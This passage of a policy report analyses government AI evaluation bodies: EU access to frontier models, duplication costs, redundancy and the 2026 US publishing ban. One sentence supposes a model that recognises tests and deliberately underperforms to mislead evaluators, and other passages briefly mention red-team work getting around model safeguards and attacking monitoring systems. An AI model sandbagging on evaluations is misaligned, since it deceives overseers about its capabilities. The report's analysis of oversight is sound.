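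If the incident did matter, it supports the claim that testers create security risks for developers. But the tester in this case was the largest in the world. A larger body runs more tests, and more dangerous ones, so it has more chances to cause an incident, although it also has more people to repair the damage.

The EU's experience suggests that a large market gives a regulator leverage, but that the leverage works slowly. Anthropic was not selling Mythos freely in Europe, so the Commission could not threaten sales of that model. Its only leverage was the company's concern for its other products and its future relations with the EU. The EU got access to Mythos 5 after three months of talks, at about the time Anthropic replaced it with a newer version.

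These events are few and mostly involve one company and a family of models with unusual hacking ability. For less dangerous models, governments have less reason to interfere, and a developer's choice may depend more on which testers are useful and easy to work with. The argument against small bodies could be right in those cases. The Mythos disputes mainly show that making a body bigger does not solve the problem when another government controls access.

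### The EU's power to demand access

The EU is the exception to voluntary access. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its new powers, which the AI Office exercises, come from four articles listed by 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai:

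- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and obtain access for that purpose.
- Article 93 lets it require corrective measures, which can include withdrawing a model from the market.
- Article 101 lets it fine a developer.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million, which includes the leading developers.

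Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model only when the information it has collected is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or when it is investigating risks on a European scale. Its access can include the programming interface and source code.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, received extra questions. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. By early December there was no public sign that it had used Article 92 to force a developer to give it access to a model.

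The power may still have had some effect. In May a Commission spokesperson said the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once enforcement began. ENISA's access came within six weeks of the start of enforcement, and Anthropic may have preferred to agree terms before anyone could compel it. But the talks had started in May and the American restrictions had held them up, so the timing is weak evidence for the law's influence.

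The law may also be least useful for the models that governments most want to see. It applies to models that companies place on the EU market, and a developer can keep a new model in the US for months. The Commission would then have a weaker legal claim to access, even if the model could threaten European networks.

Staffing is a further limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. The UK institute, unlike the EU, has no right to demand a model, but it has more than 100 technical staff, about three times as many people as the EU unit.

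### Models that need no permission

A small body can test an open-weight model without offering the developer anything. It can also remove the safeguards, train the model further and repeat a test years later. The developer can't withdraw access or change the model during testing.

The drawback of relying on open-weight models is that they lag behind the best closed ones, by four to seven months on hacking, the UK institute estimates. The estimate combines two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The institute gives the longer gap less weight because it used fewer networks than tasks.

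Kimi K3, which came out in July, completed 17 steps on average on "The Last Ones", compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 from February and 22 for Mythos Preview from April. On this one network, it had caught up with a closed model about five months older but not with one about three months older.

The UK institute estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a gap of four to seven months between open-weight and closed models means that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. A body that tests only open-weight models will miss the newest dangers, but it will learn about abilities that any attacker can use without a company watching. Those abilities may be more urgent for a small country than the abilities of a model that only 100 American organisations can run.

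Small bodies can afford these runs. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models they matched. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460. A small body would still need the simulated network and people who can interpret the results.

This route has clear limits, because the UK institute's results cover only hacking and don't show that open-weight models will soon match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. But the institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

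Small bodies can also buy ordinary access to closed models after release, but they are then testing with the safeguards on and too late to affect the launch.

### Would bargaining together help?

Joint bargaining could make it worthwhile for a developer to give small countries access. Suppose ten small countries can each offer a developer goodwill worth $50,000, and serving any tester costs the developer $300,000. None of them would get access alone. If they shared one team and one secure facility, they would offer $500,000 of goodwill for the same cost, and the developer would gain by agreeing. The developer would also face one security risk instead of ten.

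When small bodies seek access as a group, pooling increases the goodwill they can offer a developer more than it increases their expertise. Ten teams that can run the same public tests would find mostly the same flaws, so a developer would gain little from their combined work. A group is more attractive to developers if its members have different skills.

ENISA's access to Mythos is the closest thing to real evidence on this question. The Commission negotiated for 27 countries and won the first known expansion of Mythos access to a government body outside the US and the UK. No member state was known to have obtained access on its own. But ENISA's access came late, was limited to defence and was one version behind, and Germany or France might have obtained similar terms if either had tried. OpenAI offered its model to the Commission and began contacting member states separately, so it was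 willing to deal with both.

The EU may soon provide a better test of whether small bodies get worse access. The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. If the platform satisfies developers, the EU won't have to negotiate security from scratch for each model, and the next agreement should take less than three months.

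One minister's lobbying apparently restored British access without a coalition, 17 days after the White House request became public. But the UK is a close American ally with an institute that developers value, and a smaller country could not count on the same response.

A coalition also cannot overrule the developer's home government. If the US again blocked foreign nationals from a model, ten bodies with a joint agreement would all lose access. A group might persuade the US government more easily than one small country could, but the events of 2026 did not test that.

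## How much is wasted when many countries test the same models?

If ten countries each built their own hacking tests, they would spend about $25 million a year on work that one of them could do for all ten. The actual waste is much smaller, because few of the existing bodies build such tests. Ten separate programmes would also need about 60 more specialists than a shared one, which is a more serious problem than the money because specialists are harder to find.

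Repeated work is wasteful duplication only if it adds neither new information nor protection against another body's failure. Suppose the UK institute has built a set of hacking tasks and would lend it to France. France would be duplicating work if it paid experts to write a nearly identical set, but it would learn something new by running the British tasks on a model the UK institute hasn't tested.

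How much is wasted when two bodies test the same model depends partly on whether they ask the same questions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 percent range for its success rate on similar questions is 74 to 89 percent. A second body that asks the same 100 questions might catch a mistake in the first test, but it barely narrows that range. If it asks 100 different questions of the same kind and the model gets the same score, the combined range narrows to about 77 to 88 percent.

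### The avoidable cost

Suppose *n* bodies each pay a fixed cost *F* a year to test in one field, and they could have shared a fraction *s* of it. Somebody has to pay for the shared part once, so

avoidable cost = (*n* − 1) × *s* × *F*

In the earlier estimate for hacking tests, *F* was $4.29 million. Simulated networks, tasks and human baselines made up $2.79 million of that, so *s* is about 65 percent. The rest pays for a secure test environment and staff to write reports and deal with developers, which each body needs for itself.

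| Fraction that could be shared (*s*) | Two bodies | Five bodies | Ten bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.1m | $4.3m | $9.7m |
| 65% | $2.8m | $11.2m | $25.1m |
| 90% | $3.9m | $15.4m | $34.7m |

The low value might apply if governments shared only software and methods, and the high one if they also shared a test environment. Ten bodies that could share a quarter of their fixed costs waste less than five that could share 65 percent. One can therefore tell little about waste from the number of institutes without also knowing how much they could have shared.

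With *s* at 65 percent, the avoidable share of total spending is 24 percent for two bodies and 43 percent for ten. This share stays below 48 percent however many countries join, because each new body also pays for its own staff and test runs.

Sharing would save less if each additional body needed two staff, at a total of $500,000 a year, to adapt borrowed tests and negotiate their use. The saving for ten bodies would then fall from $25.1 million to $20.6 million, and if *s* were below about 12 percent, sharing would cost more than it saved. However, the formula includes only fixed costs. If all ten bodies tested the same 12 models, the nine repeated rounds of testing would cost another $14 million, though some of those rounds would catch errors.

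These figures apply only if every body runs a full programme, which most can't afford. The US, Singaporean, Canadian and Australian bodies together have about $35 million a year, if Australia's money covers four years. That total excludes the EU, Japan, South Korea, France and Kenya, which have no clear yearly budgets. The four bodies would waste $35 million a year at most, if they spent all of it repeating British work. Their duplicated testing must cost considerably less, because much of the money goes on grants, standards and advice.

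### What the bodies repeat

The bodies' official plans overlap heavily. In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) identified nine possible functions for such bodies. Most of the network's members planned to focus on the same seven, including research, building test tools and testing models. *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025), an Oxford policy brief, also found overlapping mandates and suggested coordinating some evaluation work to avoid duplication.

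Their published work overlaps less. The table draws mainly on the publication lists of the AI Security Institute and NIST. A dash means no clear example turned up, though the body may have done such work without publishing it.

| Field | UK institute | US center | Other bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 96 short tasks and several simulated networks | 285 challenges taken from a university platform | – |
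| Biology and chemistry | Whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools | A chemistry benchmark made with Scale AI | – |
| Safeguards | Automated ways around safeguards; attacks on developers' monitoring systems | Joint check of Kimi K3 | – |
| Software, science and mathematics | – | Its own programming test, plus outside benchmarks | – |
| Language and effects on users | Persuasion; whether AI admits to being AI, in five languages | – | – |
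| Test software and methods | Inspect and related tools | Statistical methods and guidance | Singapore's Project Moonshot toolkit; guidance from Canada, France and Singapore |

The UK and US bodies overlap most in testing hacking ability, and both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. The American report, which the center published in May under its old name, CAISI, put the model about eight months behind the best American ones. That estimate used nine benchmarks across five fields, and only one benchmark measured hacking. The British test, published in July, covered only hacking and put the model five months behind on short tasks.

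The British short-task test probably came closest to duplicating American work. The American center had already found that V4 Pro solved 32 percent of its hacking challenges, against 46 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The UK institute also placed V4 Pro below Opus 4.6, at about the level of the older Opus 4.5. But the institute needed a score on its own tasks to compare the model with those it had tested in 2025. It also ran V4 Pro on a simulated network, for which the American report had no result, and found that it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier.

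Repeating the short tasks cost very little. The UK institute, AISI, made five attempts at each of 70 tasks and reports that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task on those it solved reliably. Even at ten times that cost per attempt, all 350 attempts would have cost under $1,000. Building two sets of hacking tasks is the expensive part, but it isn't all waste, because together they cover more kinds of attack than either does alone.

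The center also avoided most of the cost of building tests for its V4 Pro report by taking seven of the nine benchmarks from companies, competitions and researchers. It developed the other two itself. Two months later, the two governments avoided more duplication by testing Kimi K3 together.

The two bodies also tend to publish on different models. Apart from the joint tests, the American center, CAISI, has mostly published evaluations of models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. It assessed Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking after the model's release in November 2025. The UK institute has published more on American models, such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But CAISI also has agreements with American developers, so its unpublished tests may repeat British ones.

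Duplication is hardest to judge in biology. The UK institute labels only two of its listed posts "Chem-Bio", both from October 2026, although it has tested models for chemical and biological misuse since 2024. For chemistry, the American center worked with Scale AI, a company that published a benchmark called DualChem in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge a model's chemistry risks. Several governments may be paying experts to write similar questions about pathogens or toxic chemicals without knowing it.

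Duplication can also happen within one country. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that since June 2026 the US has had a classified process for benchmarking models alongside the center's work. In July NIST, which hosts the center, announced another evaluation platform that grades models on data it doesn't release (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The three efforts may have different purposes, but merging national bodies wouldn't remove overlap among them.

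Some overlap with older institutions may be useful. Araujo and colleagues discuss the criticism that safety institutes repeat the work of standards bodies. Their answer, as summarised by Iyer (2024) in *From Safety to Innovation*, is that overlapping mandates aren't necessarily bad, because multilateral organisations are often too slow to keep up with AI. This argument gives less support to overlap among the institutes themselves.

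### Free tools and their limits

Governments already share part of the fixed cost through Inspect, the UK institute's free evaluation software. It gives a model tasks and tools, scores the results and keeps detailed logs. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The American center used Inspect's built-in agent to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its tests shared some software with the UK institute's separate tests of that model.

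Apollo Research abandoned its own evaluation software after trying Inspect for three months. According to AISI, Apollo said that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR has used Inspect as the base for its own system for running evaluations in the cloud. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main software, so the UK also gets outside help with a tool it would need anyway.

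In June 2026 the UK institute also released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of the infrastructure an evaluation body needs. It explains how to isolate untrusted code, manage and audit calls to developers' models, and host large open-weight models. The institute says every team attempting serious evaluation has built much of this from scratch.

If these tools spare each new body six months of work by two engineers, each body saves about $250,000. Nine bodies would save $2.25 million, which is useful but less than a tenth of the avoidable cost of ten hacking-test programmes. Most of the remaining avoidable cost is in the tests.

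Knowing how to run a test efficiently can save more money than avoiding a repeat. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that, in one comparison, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how the agent was set up. At that extreme, a body with the wasteful setup would spend as much on one round of testing as a body with the efficient setup would on 33.

Free software doesn't always stop governments from building their own. By late 2024 Singapore had Project Moonshot, another toolkit for testing language models. The two may suit different users, and competition can improve software, but both need maintenance. Free tools could also raise total spending. The UK institute presents the Playbook as a way for organisations to build their own version of the institute, and more governments may try as this gets easier. CEPA lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China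 among the countries that have set up institutes since the International Network began.

Test content is harder to share than software. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold:

- Questions and answers about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks could help an attacker.
- Details of successful ways around a model's safeguards could serve as instructions for misuse.
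- Test questions lose their value if they end up in the training data of later models.

Trusted governments can still see some of this. The Canadian institute suggests sending safeguard findings securely to developers or to members of the International Network, and sharing hazardous data only with vetted recipients who need it. Everyone else would get a description of how the evaluator built and checked the dataset, perhaps with harmless examples. A second body could copy the method but would still have to pay experts to write the questions.

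The value of *s* therefore varies by country. For a close ally it might be 65 percent in hacking. A country outside the trusted group might get only the software, and 25 percent would be a high estimate. That country has to duplicate work or go without it. Political decisions can also lower *s*. When the American center stopped publishing its research, for example, other governments had a harder time building on its work.

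### Work that only one country will do

A government may care about questions that no foreign body has a reason to answer. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might accept it in Korean or Swahili. The Canadian institute notes that the language and style of a prompt can determine an evaluation's result. Some correct answers also depend on place and time, such as the institute's example of who Canada's prime minister is.

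Tests on local infrastructure are even less likely to duplicate work done abroad. The UK institute used frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. A French test of the same models on French government servers would find different errors. The American center has also agreed to help test the AI that federal agencies buy, and the results will depend partly on how those agencies use it.

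Even a test designed for one country can reuse parts of other countries' tests. A Korean team testing whether a model's safeguards work in Korean can borrow the software, scoring rules and list of dangerous topics, but it has to pay for new prompts, Korean-speaking reviewers and checks that the scoring still works. If the parts it could borrow make up 40 percent of the cost of building the whole test alone, rebuilding them wastes that 40 percent. Countries that share a language can share more, so Germany and Austria have little need for separate German versions.

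France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to decide first what decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step, according to the summary in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This advice helps separate useful national work from copying. If Canada would issue the same warning to its banks whether or not it repeated a British hacking test, it should probably spend the money on testing the banks' own systems.

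### Is money the main cost?

The sums are arguably too small to worry about. The $25 million a year for ten hacking programmes is tiny compared with the tens of billions that the largest AI companies spend. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits, more than ten times that $25 million. Repeating ordinary test runs is cheaper still. One public leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks, so nine more teams could repeat this for about $360,000.

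But evaluation bodies pay for tests out of their own budgets. Rebuilding $2.79 million worth of hacking tests would take about 40 percent of the Canadian institute's yearly budget and 35 percent of Singapore's. According to the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* page, Canada instead funds outside research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and takes part in joint tests. This looks sensible for a body of that size.

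The stronger objection to duplication is the number of specialists it requires, because a government can add $3 million to a budget in one decision but can't create seven experienced specialists that way. In the hacking estimate, seven staff build the networks and tasks, so ten separate programmes need 70 such people, compared with seven for one shared programme. The extra 63 equal more than half the technical staff that the UK institute reports.

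Splitting the experts among many countries can also leave every team too small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people in the world are able and willing to work in government testing models for biological risks, and that credible work takes a team of 15. They could staff four such teams, but if ten countries hired six people each, no country would have enough. The formula for avoidable cost leaves out this loss because it assumes that each body finishes its tests to the same standard.

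However, a national institute can add experts to the field as well as compete for existing ones. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. Some of those people presumably accepted lower pay to serve their own country and wouldn't have done so to work in Washington or Brussels. Security clearance requirements also keep many foreigners out of sensitive jobs.

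Splitting the pool of qualified testers among countries probably does the most harm in biology, where testers need both laboratory knowledge and experience with AI. It matters less for running existing hacking tests, because security companies train many people with the relevant skills. In either field, a new institute does more good by recruiting people who would otherwise have stayed out of government than by hiring staff from another evaluation body.

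Developers' time is scarce for a similar reason. If supporting one government tester before a launch takes one engineer two weeks, ten testers take 20 weeks of work per model. Over 12 models that is 240 weeks, or about five full-time engineers. A large company can easily pay them, but all ten testers would want help in the same two weeks from the few people who know the new model well. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* reports that some developers said they had chosen to work with the UK institute because it did the best work. Choosing testers this way limits duplication, but it also lets developers decide who examines them.

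The burden on companies would grow if testing became compulsory in many countries. CSIS warns that requiring a company to prove a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions would be inefficient and often prohibitively expensive. Most evaluation bodies cannot require testing, so for now this concern is mainly about future rules.

International meetings take up officials' time too. CSIS lists the G7, the UN, the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization among the forums competing for a small group of officials who understand AI safety. CEPA calls the overlapping efforts a "cacophony". Suppose an expert attends two meetings a year in each of five forums, and each meeting takes a week with preparation and travel. That is ten weeks, about a fifth of a working year. A body with 100 technical staff would lose about 0.2 percent of its working time, but a unit of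 five would lose about 4 percent, probably from one of its most experienced people.

Agreements between pairs of countries add to the work. The UK institute has announced partnerships with the American, French, Canadian and Australian bodies and a joint statement with Germany. If all ten members of the International Network made separate agreements with one another, they would have 45 to negotiate and keep up to date. CSIS recommended in 2024 that the network begin with a few specific projects, partly because cooperation takes up staff time.

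## What does having several bodies protect against?

Having several evaluation bodies protects well against a problem that disables one of them, but does little if the problem disables them all. In 2026, an order in Washington stopped the US center from publishing its tests, while the UK institute went on publishing its own. But extra testers would have made no difference that June, when American restrictions led Anthropic to take down two models for everyone.

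### The case for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau opened a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, with an airliner that had rudder trouble. The pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft and landed safely. Landau attributed the reliability of airliners to this kind of redundancy and thought public agencies needed it too, at a time when reformers treated overlap between agencies as waste.

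The mathematics came from John von Neumann, who proved that enough redundancy can make a system more reliable than any of its parts. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Landau drew the lesson that reliability grows geometrically when redundancy grows only arithmetically. Suppose each evaluation body has a chance *p* of failing in a given year, meaning that it can't provide findings others can use. If the bodies fail independently, the chance that all *n* of them fail is

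*pⁿ*

If *p* is 20 percent, a single body fails in one year out of five. Two bodies both fail in one year out of 25, and three all fail in one year out of 125. Each extra body costs about as much as the one before and removes four fifths of the remaining risk that all of them fail.

The assumed 20 percent isn't extreme, because a single body depends on several things that all have to work. Acquisition Talk gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each 99 percent reliable, which succeeds only 36.6 percent of the time. An evaluation body needs staff, money, access to models, a working test environment and permission to publish. If each is in place in 95 percent of years, independently of the others, at least one is missing in about 23 percent of years.

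Landau also thought that overlap exposes mistakes. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he wrote that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. Similarly, if a government has only one tester and that tester wrongly reports that a model can't break into a network, there is no second result to contradict it.

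In *The arrogance of optimism*, Landau and Chisholm (1988) argued against efficiency as a goal for public bodies. One of their examples was Chrysler, which eliminated its parts inventory to save money. A strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that weren't on strike, because those plants had no parts in reserve.

Even they accepted that there is an optimal amount to spend on reliability, and advised adding redundancy where a failure could end the entire programme rather than everywhere. A Boeing 747 has three inertial navigation systems for this reason. In AI evaluation, the ability to test closed models before release probably needs redundancy, since few bodies have it. Most routine work can go without a backup because delays do little damage, as when a paper on statistical methods comes out a month late.

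Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985) developed the theory of redundancy and applied it to public transport planning in American cities. Bendor showed that redundancy can still improve reliability when failures are correlated, as long as they don't always coincide. This matters for evaluation bodies, which are not independent because they deal with the same few developers and use many of the same methods.

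The evaluation bodies also aren't exact substitutes. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, by Blanken and Lepore, distinguishes "true redundancy" from expanded capacity, diversification and overlapping missions. If the UK institute hires more testers because companies are releasing more models, it has expanded its capacity but hasn't gained a backup. The British and American bodies have overlapping missions. Both can test a model's hacking ability, but neither could take over the other's whole programme at short notice.

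### When they fail together

Landau's arithmetic becomes much less impressive once a single event can disable every body. Call the yearly chance of such an event *c*. If it doesn't happen, the bodies fail independently as before, so the chance that all *n* fail is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ*

| Bodies | No common cause | *c* = 1% | *c* = 5% | *c* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20.8% | 24% | 28% |
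| 2 | 4% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

With *c* at 5 percent, the second body reduces the risk by about 15 percentage points and the third by another three. The next seven together reduce it by less than one point. Once there are three bodies, halving *c* would reduce the risk far more than adding others.

Besides failures linked by an outside event, the engineering paper *Redundancy Killers* (1998) covers cascades, in which one part's failure brings down another. If the UK institute closed, a small body that relied on its simulated networks might soon have no usable hacking tests. The small body would therefore be no backup for the UK institute, even though a list of members would show them as separate.

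Bodies can also make the same mistake without influencing each other. Unverifiable World's *Borrowed Judgment* describes a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had many programmers independently write software to the same specification. The programs tended to fail in the same places because the same parts of the problem were hard for everyone. A model that recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them could mislead ten separate teams in the same way.

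The same source gives a formula for how much averaging several judgements helps. If each body's estimate has an error variance of σ² and the correlation between any two bodies' errors is ρ, the variance of the average of *N* estimates is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*N*

If the errors in different bodies' estimates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten estimates reduces the variance by 45 percent, which is less than the reduction from averaging two independent ones. Adding more estimates can never reduce it by more than half. The correlation for real evaluation bodies is unknown, but it must be higher if they use the same tasks, tools and prompts.

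### Raising an alarm and giving clearance

Whether extra testers make a release safer depends on each tester's powers. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover two opposite errors. NASA can launch a shuttle that should have stayed on the ground, or hold back one that was ready to fly. If every checker must approve a launch, which engineers call a serial arrangement, the first error becomes rarer and the second more common. If approval from any one checker is enough, a parallel arrangement, the reverse happens.

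Heimann's 1997 book *Acceptable Risks* also applied the theory to the Food and Drug Administration's handling of AIDS drugs, where the possible errors were approving a harmful drug and delaying one that patients urgently needed.

The difference is large even with three testers. Suppose their errors are independent, and each has a 30 percent chance of missing a serious danger and a 10 percent chance of flagging a harmless model as dangerous.

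| Rule | Dangerous model gets through | Harmless model held back |
|---|---|---|
| A single tester decides | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of three can stop the release | 2.7% | 27% |
| Two of three decide | 22% | 2.8% |
| Any one of three can clear the release | 66% | 0.1% |

With ten testers, the two extreme rules become almost unusable. If any one tester could stop a release, they would hold back 65 percent of harmless models. If any one tester could clear a release, 97 percent of dangerous models would get through.

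Most evaluation bodies cannot stop or clear a release, so in practice the rule depends on how companies and ministers use their findings. If a developer can choose its testers and quote the most favourable report, the arrangement works much like the last row of the table, and more bodies would give the developer more chances of a good result. Publishing every body's findings, or at least the fact that it tested the model, makes selective quoting harder.

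Letting any single body raise an alarm suits tests of capability, where false alarms are easier to catch. If one team reports that a model broke into a simulated network and can produce the logs, nine failed attempts by other teams don't disprove the finding. The other teams can check whether the model cheated or the network had a mistake in it. A judgement that a model is too risky to release is harder to check, so one body's objection should lead to an investigation but perhaps not block the release.

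### Will they all try as hard?

The calculations so far assume that a tester works equally hard whether or not someone else is testing the same model. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) drops that assumption. In its game-theoretic model, a political leader decides how many agencies to assign to a task, and the agencies choose their own policies or levels of effort. Each agency may prefer to leave the hard work to the others, so several agencies together can achieve less than one would alone.

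Suppose a lone tester misses 10 percent of serious flaws, and adding a second makes both careless enough to miss 35 percent each. If their misses are independent, together they will miss about 12 percent, which is worse than one tester alone. They break even when each misses about 32 percent, the square root of the original rate. Two independent testers can therefore be much less careful than a lone tester and still miss fewer flaws together.

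There is little direct evidence that AI evaluation bodies slacken in this way. Japan's plan to use its partners' tests could just as well be a sensible way for a small body to save money. The risk seems greatest when two bodies share a task without agreeing who is responsible for what, because each may assume that the other has read the suspicious logs.

In a similar debate about nuclear security, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at a plant can make it less secure, partly because guards leave the work to one another and managers take more risks when they feel well protected. In the same way, a developer might release a riskier model because three governments have tested it. Bunn's *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* reports some evidence of such side effects at American plants that tightened security after September 2001. But Bunn also notes that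 Sagan's argument is only a reason for care in deciding how many guards to hire, and doesn't prove that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

In Ting's model, redundancy can also help a leader whose agencies have different aims from the leader's, though it helps less if even one agency has similar aims. Redundancy may be unnecessary if the leader can take the job away from an agency that performs badly. A government can threaten its own evaluation body with this, but it has no such power over a foreign body it relies on.

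### One, two or ten bodies for $100 million

Suppose several governments have $100 million a year between them and want to cover five fields, such as hacking and biology. They could fund one body, two bodies with $50 million each, or ten with $10 million each. Assume again that each body has a 20 percent chance of failing in a given year and that there is a 5 percent chance of an event that disables all of them.

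If size made no difference to quality, ten bodies would be the safest choice, with a 5.0 percent chance that none of them could produce a finding. That chance would be 24 percent with one body and 8.8 percent with two, so adding a second body would provide most of the protection.

If credible work requires at least $8 million per field, the low end of the estimate for a specialist body, one large body would meet the threshold with $20 million per field, and two bodies would each meet it with $10 million per field. Ten bodies that each tried to cover all five fields would have only $2 million per field, so none of them could do credible work, even in a year when nothing went wrong.

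The ten bodies could pass the threshold by specialising, with two in each field.

| Arrangement | Chance that a given field has no credible tester | Chance that at least one of the five fields has none |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 24% | 24% |
| Two bodies, each covering all fields | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten bodies, each covering all fields | 100% | 100% |
| Ten specialists, two per field | 8.8% | 22.5% |

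Any given field is equally likely to lose all its testers with two large bodies or ten specialists. If both large bodies fail, all five fields lose their testers at once. The specialists are more likely to leave at least one field without testers, but usually only one. Governments that fear losing testing in every field at once should prefer the specialists, while those that need every field covered every year should prefer the two large bodies.

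The comparison probably overstates how reliable the specialists are, because small bodies are more likely to fail than large ones. They have fewer people to replace someone who leaves and less money to repair a damaged test environment. If a $10 million body failed in 40 percent of years, a field with two of them would have no credible tester in 20 percent of years. At a failure rate of about 45 percent, the pair would be no more reliable than the single $100 million body.

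Landau and Chisholm were hostile to efficiency, but they too put effectiveness first. They called it "just plain dumb" to make an ineffective organisation efficient, and creating several ineffective organisations is no better.

### What happened when the US center went quiet

The restrictions on the US center in 2026 are the clearest test so far of whether other bodies can do the work of one that is restricted. Transformer reported that in May, a month after the White House removed the center's new director, the Commerce Department deleted without explanation a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models.

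Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, soon objected to the order. In a letter of June 26 (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), he raised the reported ban with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd wanted publication to resume, and in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) his office presented this as a way to keep America's competitive edge.

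By November the center still had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reports that critics feared officials or industry could influence the center's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. Both could be true, since a body can gain influence within its own government while becoming less useful to everyone else.

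Two sources told Transformer in the summer that the center was still testing frontier models and doing research. Some of its work still reached the public through partners after the publishing ban. Its joint report with the UK institute on Kimi K3 came out in July, and in October Scale AI released the chemistry benchmark it had made with the center.

Other evaluators' publications replaced much of the public information about models' hacking ability, so people could still find out whether it was improving. The UK institute published its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in July and of OpenAI's Astra models in December. METR continued to track the length of tasks the best models can complete.

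They didn't replace the center's comparisons in areas other than hacking, such as those in its V4 Pro report, so the public lost its main official source on how Chinese models compare in fields like mathematics and software.

Foreign bodies also couldn't show how the American government was testing models. The government finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but didn't make it public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for information and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director still refused to hand over key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

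The UK institute was also impaired for part of the same period, though neither body shut down. It first paused its hacking tests, and then in September it lost early access to some American models at the White House's request.

If two bodies were each impaired in a fifth of all months, independently of each other, both would be impaired in the same month about once every two years, so a single overlap is weak evidence of a common cause. But the British loss of access and the American publishing ban both came from decisions in Washington. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the September request, and its head was one of the two officials Budd asked about the ban. One government can restrict the work of both founding bodies, even though they belong to different governments.

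### What have second evaluators found?

Second evaluators have found flaws that developers missed, but there is much less evidence of one government body catching another's mistakes. In late 2024 the two founding bodies published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each ran its own tests in fields such as hacking and biology, and both got past Claude's safeguards with known techniques. Their agreement made the finding about safeguards more believable, but it didn't show how often a second body would overturn the first one's conclusion, and both models are long out of date.

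The vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic credited to the UK institute in 2026 are better evidence that a second look is useful, because the companies had strong reasons to find these flaws themselves and knew their own models better than any outsider. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in what was in effect a third look, after Anthropic's and the institute's. It isn't clear whether the institute had tried the same approach, so this doesn't prove that its tests were poor.

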